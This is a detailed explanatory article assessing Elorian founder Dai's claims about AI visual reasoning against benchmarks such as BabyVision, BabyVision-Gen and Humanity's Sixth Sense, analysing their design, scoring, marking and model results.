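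ARC-AGI-3 now looks like a better test of memory and exploration than of vision. Dai had already complained to investors that the pictures in the ARC-AGI puzzles were tiny, and his objection also applies to ARC-AGI-3, whose frames are only 64 pixels wide. A photograph of a bar at that size would not show enough detail for anyone to count the bottles.

Han and colleagues' other experiments had more mixed results. When they rendered the same games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12 and the model needed 20,640 actions. On the still pictures of mazes and tangled lines, more than a third of the answers were wrong even with the tools. But VISTA also beat the novice human baseline on a set of 34 browser games with more varied graphics. Looking at an image again clearly fixes many errors, but those that remain are mostly where Dai would expect them.

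### Seeing without drawing

A study posted on a forum in November 2026 more directly challenges the idea that models need to make images. It found that GPT-6 Astra could recognise a picture from its raw pixel values without drawing it. The model had to combine the values into something like a picture internally. If it can do that, it may not need to draw a visible one.

Astra can do a surprising amount without written reasoning as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 benchmarks with no chain of thought, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten. It did particularly well on puzzles that seem to require several steps. Its estimated limit was in line with a figure of 30 minutes for mathematics, measured by how long people take to solve the same problems. The forecasters behind the estimate had not expected models to pass seven minutes until about 2028.

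Dai could fairly reply that recognising a picture isn't visual reasoning in his sense, since he counts it among the traditional problems that a rabbit can solve. The experiment would be direct evidence against his view only if Astra used its internal picture to count a crowd or plan a route.

Dai's earlier doubt, that people born blind reason as well as anyone, is harder to answer. He changed his mind because models were making slow progress with pictures, which is a good reason to work on vision but doesn't really answer the doubt. Blind people can use touch, sound and movement to learn the layout of a building and plan a route through it, without needing a picture.

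Dai's favourite example from nature has the same weakness. He told Roko's Basilisk that an eagle catching a sparrow in mid-air has to reason about speed, drag and turbulence, presumably without language. This is a good argument that reasoning doesn't have to be verbal, but there is no reason to think the eagle produces a series of finished pictures either. Both examples fit hidden spatial reasoning at least as well as they fit Elorian's design.

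### Whether pictures would save tokens

Dai thinks visual reasoning could make models cheaper to run. He told Roko's Basilisk that models now generate hundreds or thousands of tokens while reasoning, most of them hidden from the user, and that a few image edits could replace many of them. Users can also lower a picture's resolution to save computation, which they can't do with a computer program. He hopes to match the overall cost of text models.

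Pictures can take fewer tokens than numbers. In Han and colleagues' experiments, one frame of a game took about 4,000 tokens as a grid of numbers and 308 as a picture. Over a whole game, the model used 71.9 million tokens with grids and 30.7 million with pictures. It did about as well with smaller pictures of 77 tokens each, but worse with 20-token ones.

Those are pictures the model read, but Elorian's model also has to make pictures. If making a picture takes as many tokens as reading one, ten drawings at 308 tokens each would use about 3,000 tokens, roughly as many as the long written chains Dai wants to avoid. The wheelchair example would need finer drawings. A picture 1,024 pixels a side took about 1,229 tokens in the same experiments, so ten drawings of that size would use more than 12,000, while the trigonometry takes a few dozen.

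Drawing is most likely to save money when a single edit replaces a long description, as with the sofa in the living room. For problems that need many precise steps, it could easily cost more. Dai's hope of matching text models seems more realistic than his suggestion of saving money.

### How visual reasoning differs from a world model

A model that pictures a wheelchair moving down a hallway sounds a lot like a world model, which simulates an environment and how it changes when something acts in it. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company in this field, said a world model allows an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fortune (2026) reported that he also complained that the term was becoming a buzzword.

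In his conversation with Lorica, Dai distinguished generating from understanding. A world model has to predict correctly what happens next, while a visual reasoning model has to reach a conclusion, and the images it makes along the way matter only if they help it do that. A world model could show the wheelchair stuck at the corner without working out that the hallways need to be 2 cm wider.

In the engineering work Dai describes, the physics simulation makes the prediction, so Elorian's model can revise a part without knowing exactly how hot metal expands.

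The two overlap in practice. To redraw a wheelchair correctly, a model has to predict how the wheelchair will move, and a robot has to predict and decide. Reka already presents Rho-1 as one model that understands, simulates and acts. If models like that succeed, customers may not care much about the distinction.

### What a person can check

The methods also differ in how easily a person can check a model's reasoning. Tool calls record which part of the picture the model enlarged and what it measured, but not necessarily how it interpreted the result. Code is the easiest to check because someone else can read the program and rerun it.

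People can also inspect a generated image. An architect could see at a glance that the model had drawn the wheelchair through a wall or shrunk it. This is an advantage of Elorian's design over hidden vectors, provided the company shows users the intermediate pictures.

But a picture may not mean the same thing to a model as it does to a person. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a red heart could push models towards solving coding problems by recursion, a technique in which a program calls itself. The models' explanations of the symbol and their written reasoning often didn't match its effect on them. The pictures that influenced models most were often harder for people to interpret.

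These preliminary findings also bear on Dai's hope that a single model will preserve meaning from one step to the next. Tartaglini and colleagues found that models sometimes interpreted their own pictures differently from what the pictures were meant to show. If Elorian rewards its model only for correct answers, the training will not specifically encourage readable drawings.

Nobody can understand a hidden vector just by looking at it, although researchers can partly decode some. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed a technique that reveals concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its answer (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). The technique is probably least useful for the thoughts that interest Dai most, which are hard to put into words.

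## BabyVision and the claim that AI sees like a small child

Bloomberg Law reported at Elorian's launch that Dai had compared the big labs' models to a three-year-old. The comparison was only about how well they interpret pictures. He later said they fall short of a six-year-old. Both ages match results from BabyVision, a benchmark Dai cites, which came out three months before the launch.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argued in *BabyVision* that the best models do well on university-level questions but fail at visual tasks that "even 3-year-olds" can solve effortlessly. The researchers came from the company UniPat AI, several universities, and developers of such models, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

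### How the researchers built the test

Chen and colleagues started from textbooks for children under 12 and from standardised tests of visual development. They defined 22 kinds of task and chose four or five pictures to represent each. They then searched the web for similar pictures and collected about 4,000, leaving out any that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge.

Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture. Two experts independently checked that each answer was unambiguous and came mostly from looking at the picture. The test has 388 questions. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short answer, such as a number.

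The researchers gave the full test to 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and to 11 main models. Each model took the test three times, at its highest reasoning setting if it had one. Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, checked the answers against the correct ones, and its results agreed with those of human markers.

### Three lines and three bins

One picture shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each at the start of a winding line. The lines cross on their way to three coloured rubbish bins, and the question is which bin each object goes into. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow and the apple core's to the green.

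Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview started with the cup, writing that its line curves down the left side, runs along the bottom and goes up to the green bin. It then followed the apple core's line along the top and down into the blue bin, which left the yellow bin for the newspaper.

The model had swapped the cup and the apple core, probably by switching lines at a crossing. It got the newspaper right only by elimination, since swapping two objects doesn't affect the third. It received no credit, because all three matches have to be right. Someone matching the objects to the bins at random would manage that one time in six.

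A child can solve this puzzle by sliding a finger along the line from the cup. The finger marks the child's place at each crossing, whereas a phrase such as "curves down" could describe several of the lines. Elorian's design should help a lot here, because a model that coloured in the cup's line as it went would always have its place marked.

Chen and colleagues blame such mistakes on a "verbalization bottleneck". Like Elorian, they think models translate pictures into language before reasoning, which isn't literally true. A weaker version of the claim is plausible, in which the model receives the picture itself but has to keep track of its progress in words.

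A training experiment gives this version some support. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on line- and path-following tasks fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers think this is because the training mainly encourages longer written reasoning, which helps least with following a line.

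The experiment can't rule out the other explanation, that the encoder blurred the crossings before any reasoning began. Longer reasoning wouldn't fix that either. The drop was also small, and the trained model got better at metro maps, which involve following lines too.

### The scores in January 2026

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score among the models, 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for the adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, and the best model with openly available weights scored 22.2%.

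| Type of task | Examples | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Finding the odd one out, matching a shadow to a figure | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Visual tracking | Mazes, tangled lines, metro maps | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Spatial perception | Paper folding, counting stacked blocks | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Pattern recognition | Rotations, reflections, overlaid shapes | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |

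The models did best on patterns with a definite rule, such as a shape that turns by the same amount each time. Such rules are easy to put into words. The models did much worse at spotting small differences between nearly identical figures. No model scored above 26.5% when asked to find two identical figures.

The adults scored only 80% on that matching task and 77.8% on working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube. These scores and the children's results show that BabyVision is a harder test than its name suggests.

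### Whether the comparison with children holds

Chen and colleagues gave a shorter, 20-question test, BabyVision-Mini, to 80 children from a single school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had one 45-minute class period for the test.

Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above that level, and it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports scores of about 5% to 45% for the models and averages of about 40% to 90% for the children.

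The test has 20 questions, so each is worth five percentage points. If the three-year-olds averaged about 40%, they typically got eight right, while Gemini got about nine. That one-question gap is weak evidence, because a different set of 20 could easily have raised or lowered Gemini's score by two questions. The gap of about four questions between Gemini and the six-year-olds is more convincing.

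The three-year-olds got most of the questions wrong, which also contradicts the claim that children their age solve the tasks effortlessly. Some of their mistakes may have had little to do with vision, since few three-year-olds can read and many would struggle to concentrate for 45 minutes.

The comparison is good evidence that most of the models tested were worse at these puzzles than young children at one school, but weaker evidence for matching a model to a precise age. The study included no four- or five-year-olds, so even the best model can only be placed somewhere between ages three and six.

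### BabyVision-Gen, where models answer by drawing

People often solve a maze by drawing the route, so Chen and colleagues also made BabyVision-Gen, a 280-question version of the test in which the model draws its answers. The model has to trace a path or circle an option on the picture it receives, without changing anything else.

A judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared each drawing with a solution drawn by people. For a maze, the route had to match exactly. Human markers checked 280 drawings and agreed with the judge on 269.

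Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro averaged 18.3%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit got 4.8%. Nano Banana Pro's score may be a little too low, because the human markers accepted 26.8% of the drawings they checked, but most of its drawings were wrong by either count.

Visual tracking was the worst category for all three image generators in *BabyVision*. The best score was 6.7%, and none of them solved a single maze or tangled-line puzzle. These results don't support the paper's introduction, which mentions "promising gains" from image and video generators, especially in visual tracking. Nano Banana Pro did better when it only had to circle the odd one out, which it did correctly 35.4% of the time.

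This is awkward for Elorian, because drawing should help most with mazes and tangled lines. The generators could draw a clear line through a maze but couldn't work out where it should go. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that generating images isn't enough without a good understanding of the picture.

However, BabyVision-Gen doesn't test what Elorian wants to build. The generators had to produce a finished answer, not rough drawings that they could inspect and correct. Dai wants a model that alternates between drawing and written reasoning, so that it would notice if the line it drew through a maze crossed a wall. The scores on BabyVision and BabyVision-Gen also aren't directly comparable, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but will almost never draw the right route through a maze by luck.

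BabyVision-Gen therefore shows that the image generators of January 2026 couldn't reason this way on their own. It leaves open whether a model trained to both reason and generate images could. Chen and colleagues are hopeful about such combined models and mention ByteDance's Bagel as an early example.

### BabyVision scores since January

Models improved quickly on the original test. In June, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard with 68.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.6%, twice the score of the best open model in January, which had almost nine times as many parameters. Models may have used tools to get some of these scores.

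The July scores are much higher. They come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, which compares five models on several tests of vision:

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | PerceptionBench | ZeroBench, without tools | ZeroBench, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 57.2% | 23% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 59.7% | 17% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 58.5% | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 55.8% | 22% | 41% |
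| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 47.2% | 17% | 34% |

The gap between the best model and the adults had shrunk from 44 points to less than four in six months. Moonshot employees helped write BabyVision, but there is no sign that this favoured the company's own model, which came third.

The models could use Python code to answer the BabyVision questions, for example to compare two shapes pixel by pixel or follow a line through a crossing. In January, the models had to answer without it, so part of the improvement comes from using Python. On ZeroBench, another difficult set of visual questions, Python roughly doubled every model's score.

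Whether code can fix most of the mistakes in BabyVision matters a great deal to Elorian. If it can, customers have less need for a model that draws, since a person who wants an answer won't mind whether the model used Python. VISTA's tools similarly got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without generating an image.

Models may also have scored higher because they had already seen the questions, which Chen and colleagues published in January using pictures from the web. Dai's argument that benchmarks need expiry dates therefore also applies to BabyVision, the benchmark that best supports his case. But practice alone probably doesn't explain a rise of 40 points, because training on 1,400 similar puzzles added only 4.8 points to the small model's score.

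The other columns show that BabyVision scores overstate the newer models' visual ability. No model reached 60% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual perception. On ZeroBench, the best models correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the questions without tools, even though a question counts as correct if any one of five attempts is right.

### Counting real objects

Dai's usual examples involve counting. *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), from the computer-vision software company Roboflow, tests this skill on pictures of ordinary scenes. Models must give the exact number of workers standing or kneeling on a steel grid in a building pit (8), capsules left in a blister pack (22), or packets of M&M's visible in a vending machine (22).

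Claude Fable 5.2 came first in the results of 19 November 2026, with 92.8% at its high reasoning setting. Google's Gemini 4 Neon got 92.3% at its low setting. Both scores are averages of three runs, and the difference between them is too small to mean much.

Scores on the test go up in steps of about 1.35 points, which implies that the test has 74 pictures. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore miscounted in four pictures on its best run and in six on each of the others. Each picture took about eight seconds and cost about two cents.

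Few three-year-olds can count 22 capsules. Roboflow doesn't give a human score, but an adult in a hurry would probably make a few mistakes too. Dai complained in August that models still couldn't count 13 people in a room. That may have been true of the photographs he tried, since people move, overlap and hide behind furniture, but it is no longer a good description of how models count in general.

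Counting scores still vary a lot by model. The lowest score in Roboflow's table is 14.4%, and many small, cheap models get between 40% and 70%. Someone who tests one of those could easily conclude that AI can't count. Scores are also lower when a scene suggests a wrong number, as in DecoyCount, a benchmark that Elorian helped create.

### Reading scientific images

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) is a much harder test, with 161 questions about scientific images. Models can run code and inspect the images without limit. They take the test three times, and a question counts as correct only if all three answers are right.

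Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on 6 November, 64%, or 103 of the 161 questions. GPT-6 Astra was two questions behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, scored 45%. Like Astra, it solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but it was less consistent, so a scientist would have to know which of its answers to trust.

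One question shows a gel in which proteins of different weights have moved different distances. The model has to find the spot numbered 22 and read its weight from a scale at the side. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular weight).

GPT-6 Astra opened the picture, enlarged it four times and gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, but took three times as many steps. It measured positions in pixels and calculated that the spot was at 48.7 kilodaltons, while the printed number 22 next to it was at about 53.

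Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, looked at 20 images over 27 steps, drew grids and reference lines, and then answered 50 to 70. In its last drawing, it circled the printed number and the tip of the arrow but not the faint spot the arrow pointed to, so it had probably measured the label.

Grok's mistake is relevant to Elorian because the model annotated the picture as it worked. It drew carefully but marked the wrong thing. Drawing can help a model keep its place, as with the tangled lines, but the model still has to identify what to mark.

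This test is a poor way to compare AI's vision with a small child's, because no small child could read a gel. A score of 64% also reflects scientific knowledge and a strict marking rule. But the score shows that the best models can't yet be left to interpret scientific pictures unsupervised.

### A drive to a restaurant window

In October 2026, three engineers at a start-up called Axiom had GPT-6 Astra drive them to lunch. According to a Social Krave article that Simplify reprints, Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler sat in a 2024 Toyota Corolla near the drive-through lane of an In-N-Out Burger in the San Francisco Bay Area. They had connected the model to windscreen cameras and the car's power steering, and a safety driver kept one foot above the brake.

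Astra slowly steered the car to the window, and the engineers collected their food. Self-driving cars have done far more than this for years, but with software designed for driving. Astra is a general-purpose model that the engineers hadn't coached for the task.

This was a stunt rather than a test, a single short trip at low speed in a lane that leaves little choice of direction, with someone ready to stop the car. It can't show how often Astra would succeed or how it would react to a child running across the lane. The engineers themselves consider it high-stakes to put such a model in charge of a fast-moving car.

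Astra's driving still fits badly with the idea that the model sees like a three-year-old. Astra had to judge from video where the car was and which way to turn, and correct its course as it went. Dai might still count staying in a lane among the things a rabbit can do. In the same article, he calls visual reasoning "pretty essential" for robotics and says home robots are hard to imagine without it.

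### Why one age doesn't fit

Dai's April comparison with a three-year-old was a reasonable summary of BabyVision's results for the best model, but generous to most of the others. His later comparison with a six-year-old had firmer support because the gap was larger. But both comparisons described January's models and were going out of date by June.

Neither age fits the best models now, at least when they can use Python. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% in July, close to what the 12-year-olds got on the short test. The two sets of questions differ, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview got similar scores on both, so they are probably about equally hard. Dai is still right that models make visual mistakes most people wouldn't, and the low scores on PerceptionBench suggest that some of these are mistakes of basic perception.

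Gemini 3 Pro Preview's BabyVision scores are hard to summarize as an age because they vary widely between similar tasks. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so a six-year-old who can follow one tangled line can usually follow another. Gemini got 83.3% on one group of line puzzles and 13.2% on another. It also got 66.7% when counting clusters in a flat picture but only 20.5% when counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. The adults did better on the blocks, getting every question right, than on the clusters, where they got 88.9%.

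## Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what a scene implies

BabyVision tests what is visible in a picture, such as which bin a tangled line leads to. On 8 October 2026, Elorian and Scale AI, a company that labels training data and evaluates models, released a benchmark for what a picture only implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues set out to measure judgements people make at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who is in charge in a room. They call a judgement intuitive if it is fast, automatic and based on everyday experience, even when the person can't easily explain it.

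Of the 29 authors, 16 work at Elorian, including the co-founders Yinfei Yang and Seth Neel. That is most of the company.

### What the questions are like

The benchmark has 522 tasks, 288 with a still image and 234 with a video. Half the videos last more than 76 seconds, and the longest lasts 28 minutes. The tasks fall into four domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
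| Time | 134 | The green truck reverses straight back. Who is in most danger? | The man in green high-visibility clothing, directly behind it |
| Space | 176 | Which way is the wind blowing, from the striped flag? | Towards the camera |
| Social understanding | 110 | Are the people around the aircraft visitors, or crew preparing it? | Crew, because the access panels are open |
| Context | 102 | If the engine's shaft spins, does the cage around it spin too? | No, because bolts hold it to the engine casing |

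GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got all four of these wrong on each of three attempts. They answered, for example, that the wind was blowing from right to left across the picture. Elorian put three of the four in a quiz for readers in its launch post, *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026).

### From a question to a mark

Another picture in the quiz shows a long run of library shelves full of bound law journals, photographed at an angle. The question is whether two more white books would fit on the shelf. A person has to judge how thick the white books are and compare that with the gaps between the others, allowing for the angle. The correct answer is that the books would fit in the existing gaps, but the same three models all answered, on every attempt, that there was too little space.

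The questions are not multiple choice, so a model writes its own answer. Claude Opus 5 then marks it against a rubric, a list of points that the answer must contain. Claude sees the question, the rubric and a reference answer written by a person, but not the picture. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every point. For the bookshelf, "no" contradicts the reference answer, so the models got no credit.

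The rule matters more when a rubric has several points. In one video, a woman in a dark apron takes objects from other workers, and the question is why. The reference answer is that she is inspecting quality, because she takes each piece, examines it closely and returns it. In one test, GPT-6 Astra answered that she was an inspector or supervisor checking that the workers had made the pieces correctly. It left out that she returned them, so it met half the rubric and got no credit.

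Most people would probably accept Astra's answer. But such harsh grading can affect only a minority of the tasks, since 71.5% have a rubric with a single point.

### How 3,466 questions became 522

Trained annotators chose pictures and videos from openly licensed collections and wrote 3,466 tasks. Each task had to pass three rounds of independent review. Reviewers could pass a task, drop it or send it back for changes, and a task sent back had to start the reviews again. After the first round 1,164 tasks remained, after the second 559 and after the third 522, or 15.1% of the original total.

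The reviewers removed tasks that tested only perception, including any whose answer became obvious when part of the picture was enlarged. They also removed tasks that needed calculation or expert knowledge, and kept a task only if they agreed unanimously on its answer. Most of the 2,302 tasks rejected in the first round either showed the answer plainly or left room for disagreement.

None of these rules favours questions that models get wrong, so the low scores are more informative than if the team had tested its questions on models and kept the ones the models got wrong.

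Some doubtful questions still got through. One shows a mountain landscape by Paul Bril and asks from which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered. The three models answered "the lower-left side" and got no credit, because the correct answer was the bottom edge. The two answers are so close that missing this question is weak evidence of poor intuition. Another question asks what caused a pile of debris. Astra suggested an earthquake, but the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. That question is better at testing whether a model admits ignorance than at testing what people see at a glance.

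### The scores

Twenty people answered the tasks and got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and 20 of the models scored below 40%. The models' scores are averages over up to three attempts at each task, mostly at the highest reasoning setting.

| | All tasks | Images | Videos | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
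| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.5% | 47.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 44.7% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | 21.0% | 23.3% | 18.2% | 9.4% |

Videos were harder than images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average across all 25. People found them harder too, but only by about two points.

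The models may have struggled partly because of how they received the videos. Many of them can't take a video file, so Guo and colleagues gave them still frames, two per second up to 500. For a 28-minute video, that is one frame every 3.4 seconds, and an important gesture can easily fall between frames. Some models could take even fewer frames, and Kimi K3 could take only 100.

Astra's score on the videos rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. The other three models tested this way gained between 6 and 8.5 points from 10 to 500 frames, mostly before 200. So more frames would probably help Astra on the longest videos but do little for the other models.

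Social scenes were the weakest domain for 21 of the models. They averaged 24.4% on social tasks, compared with 34.1% on the other three domains. About three-quarters of the social tasks are videos, so this weakness overlaps with the models' weakness on videos. People also did slightly worse on social tasks than on the rest, but still scored 89.1%.

### Whether a model can guess

Guo and colleagues also gave Astra the questions without the pictures or videos, to check that the wording didn't reveal the answers. Its score fell to 6.6%, and it got only four tasks right on all three attempts. One of its correct answers, that a seated musician couldn't touch the director without getting up, was a guess that happened to be true.

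This control shows that the pictures matter a great deal, but it understates how far guessing could take a model. In this run, Astra was instructed to say it didn't know, rather than guess, if it lacked information. A model that always guessed would do better, because many of the questions have only two plausible answers. A coin toss would pass half of the yes-or-no questions with one point in their rubric, so the claim in Elorian's launch post that a model "can't pass by guessing" is wrong for those questions.

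Lucky guesses raise scores, so they can't explain why the models scored so low. On the bookshelf question, three models each answered "no" three times when the correct answer was "yes". Nine random guesses would almost never all be wrong, so the models were misreading the shelf in the same way.

### Where the models go wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models by main cause. They attributed 53% to perception, where the model misread something the scene shows. Another 41% were failures to infer something the scene doesn't show directly, such as an earlier event or a person's motive. Only 5% were reasoning errors, where the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

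| Main cause | Type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive clue | Inference | 21.3% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | Perception | 19.9% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | Perception | 12.2% |
| Misread which way something faces | Perception | 12.0% |
| Took an overlap in the flat picture for a real alignment | Perception | 9.1% |
| Misread motion or the order of events | Inference | 7.9% |
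| Misread something invisible from its effects, such as the wind | Inference | 7.4% |

Astra made the mistake about overlaps with a photograph of a Wal-Mart. The question was whether the letter T in the shop's sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Astra answered that it would, because the T is vertically aligned with the stop sign. They line up in the photograph, but the stop sign isn't underneath the T in the real car park.

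Perception accounts for a surprisingly large share of the failures, given that the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks of pure perception. Guo and colleagues use the word broadly, to include judging whether an object would fit in a gap. They count missing the decisive clue as a failure of inference, but a model that overlooks a raised arm has arguably failed to see it. If missed clues counted as perception failures, perception would account for about three-quarters of the total.

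These results can't settle whether the main problem is, as Dai thinks, that models reason about pictures in words. The analysis seems to contradict him, because it classed only 5% of failures as errors of reasoning, which would leave little for a better way of reasoning to fix. But Claude Opus 5 sorted the failures using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the steps the model had taken. A blurred view of the bookshelf and bad reasoning about a clear one would both count as misjudging size.

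The same limitation affects another finding. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. The models may well share a weakness, as the bookshelf suggests. But for each task, the marker used the same question and reference answer to assess every model, which would make it more likely to give the same reason.

Google has since found a similar pattern with easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with pictures, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Because Google has no stake in Elorian's success, this is useful support for Dai's view that progress with text hasn't carried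 over to vision. But the top five models still answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try.

### More thinking and more looking

Models already generate long reasoning for questions that people answer at a glance. They used about 4,000 tokens per task on average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used more than 10,000.

Guo and colleagues tested how much this thinking helps by running three models at every effort setting. Weighted by the number of tasks in each domain, their results imply that the highest setting added about 11 points to Astra's score over the lowest, 6 to Claude Opus 5.5's and 3 to Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The researchers conclude that explicit deliberation isn't the main driver of performance. This seems fair for Gemini but too strong for Astra, whose score rose by a quarter.

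"Humanity's Sixth Sense" reports that Astra got worse in some areas when it thought harder. Its score for working out what had already happened in a scene fell from 64% to 50% between two settings. That category has 50 tasks, and the models attempted each one once in this experiment, so the fall amounts to seven tasks and could be partly chance. A more convincing example is judging whether a person or object could reach something, where Astra did no better at its highest setting than at its lowest. It got 22% of those tasks right at both, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 59% at both its lowest and highest settings.

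Tools affected some models more than others. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 388 of the tasks using Claude Code and Codex, programs from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model run code, crop a picture or extract frames from a video.

| Model | Program | Score without tools | Score with tools | Thinking tokens per task with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 43,764 |
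| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 42,237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 6,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 2,040 |

The paper's introduction calls the gains from tools modest, but Claude Opus 5 got two-thirds more tasks right with them and nearly matched the score Astra got without tools. The two Claude models also did 12 to 14 times as much thinking as usual, so the tools may not account for the whole gain. The best result was still 59.3%, far below human performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 35.8%, compared with 88.9% on BabyVision with Python, so this benchmark seems to test for a weakness that code can't easily fix.

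The tools helped with a question about which team in a rugby video probably won. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 chose the team in dark red and black because it interpreted a kneeling player in white as defeated. With tools, it extracted frames from the seconds after the final whistle, enlarged a group of players and correctly chose the team in white, several of whom had raised both arms. A person watching the clip would notice this at once, but the model took 121 steps.

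The example also weakens Guo and colleagues' claim that nobody can find the answers by "looking harder" because what the task requires was never in the frame. The players' raised arms were in the frame, and looking harder revealed them. Many of the failures were due, at least in part, to not looking closely enough. Across the four models, tools cut failures from 944 to 759, and missed clues fell from 154 to 110.

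Mistakes about overlaps fell only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a photograph doesn't show how far away anything is. In one picture, a lightbulb hangs above a bald man in red glasses, and the question is where it would land if it fell. Claude Opus 5 had correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts without tools. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a red vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It mentioned that the bulb might be half a metre behind him, then dismissed the idea.

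Opus's line was accurate, but it gave the model confidence in a wrong answer. That is a warning for Elorian, whose models are also meant to draw on pictures as they reason. Redrawing the scene from the side would be more useful because it would show the gap between the man and the bulb, but the model would first have to estimate that distance correctly. About a quarter of the failures involved size and distance, overlaps, viewpoints or lines of sight, and a new drawing might help with those. It is less clear how drawing would help a model notice that a woman has dropped her handkerchief, as in one of the social tasks.

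### How fair the comparison with people is

Elorian sells models that are meant to close the gap this benchmark measures, so a large gap is good for its business. The best protection against bias is that outsiders can check the work. The team has published the dataset and promised to release the evaluation software and marking instructions. Hired annotators wrote and reviewed the questions. Elorian still had a say in what to test, and the same models would have looked much better on a benchmark about fixing software.

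Using Claude Opus 5 as the marker is less of a problem than it sounds. Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google re-mark the answers of five models. Each pair of markers agreed on at least 96% of the answers, and all three ranked the five models in the same order. Astra scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, depending on the marker. After adjusting for each marker's overall leniency, Opus scored its own answers 0.4 points lower than expected and those of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, 1.1 points higher. Those differences are tiny next to a gap of 40 points. However, all three markers used the same reference answers, so their agreement can't show whether those answers are correct.

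The human score comes from a small sample of twenty people. The paper's figures imply one human answer per task, or about 26 tasks per person, with 486 correct answers in total. Chance alone could move the average by only about two points either way. The makeup of the group is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the twenty were annotators, who may be more careful than the general public and more familiar with what a rubric requires. The researchers also recorded confidence, and people got 85.7% right even on the 63 tasks where they were unsure of their answers, so the high score doesn't depend on a set of very easy questions.

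The rule of unanimous agreement has a larger effect on the human score. A question is kept only if all three reviewers accept its answer, so other people will probably accept it too, and a score above 90% is close to guaranteed. The 93.1% score therefore doesn't mean that people are right 93% of the time when they judge a scene at a glance. They would have disagreed more often on the thousands of discarded questions.

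But the rule doesn't explain why models do so badly. A model that judged scenes as people do would also benefit from it and score about as well as they did. Keeping questions on which sensible people disagree would be worse, because those questions have no clear right answer. The scores are best read as a measure of how often a model agrees with people on questions where people agree with each other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the tasks about emotions and intentions, warning that agreement within a narrow group of annotators doesn't prove that everyone would read a face the same way.

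### The leaderboard since October

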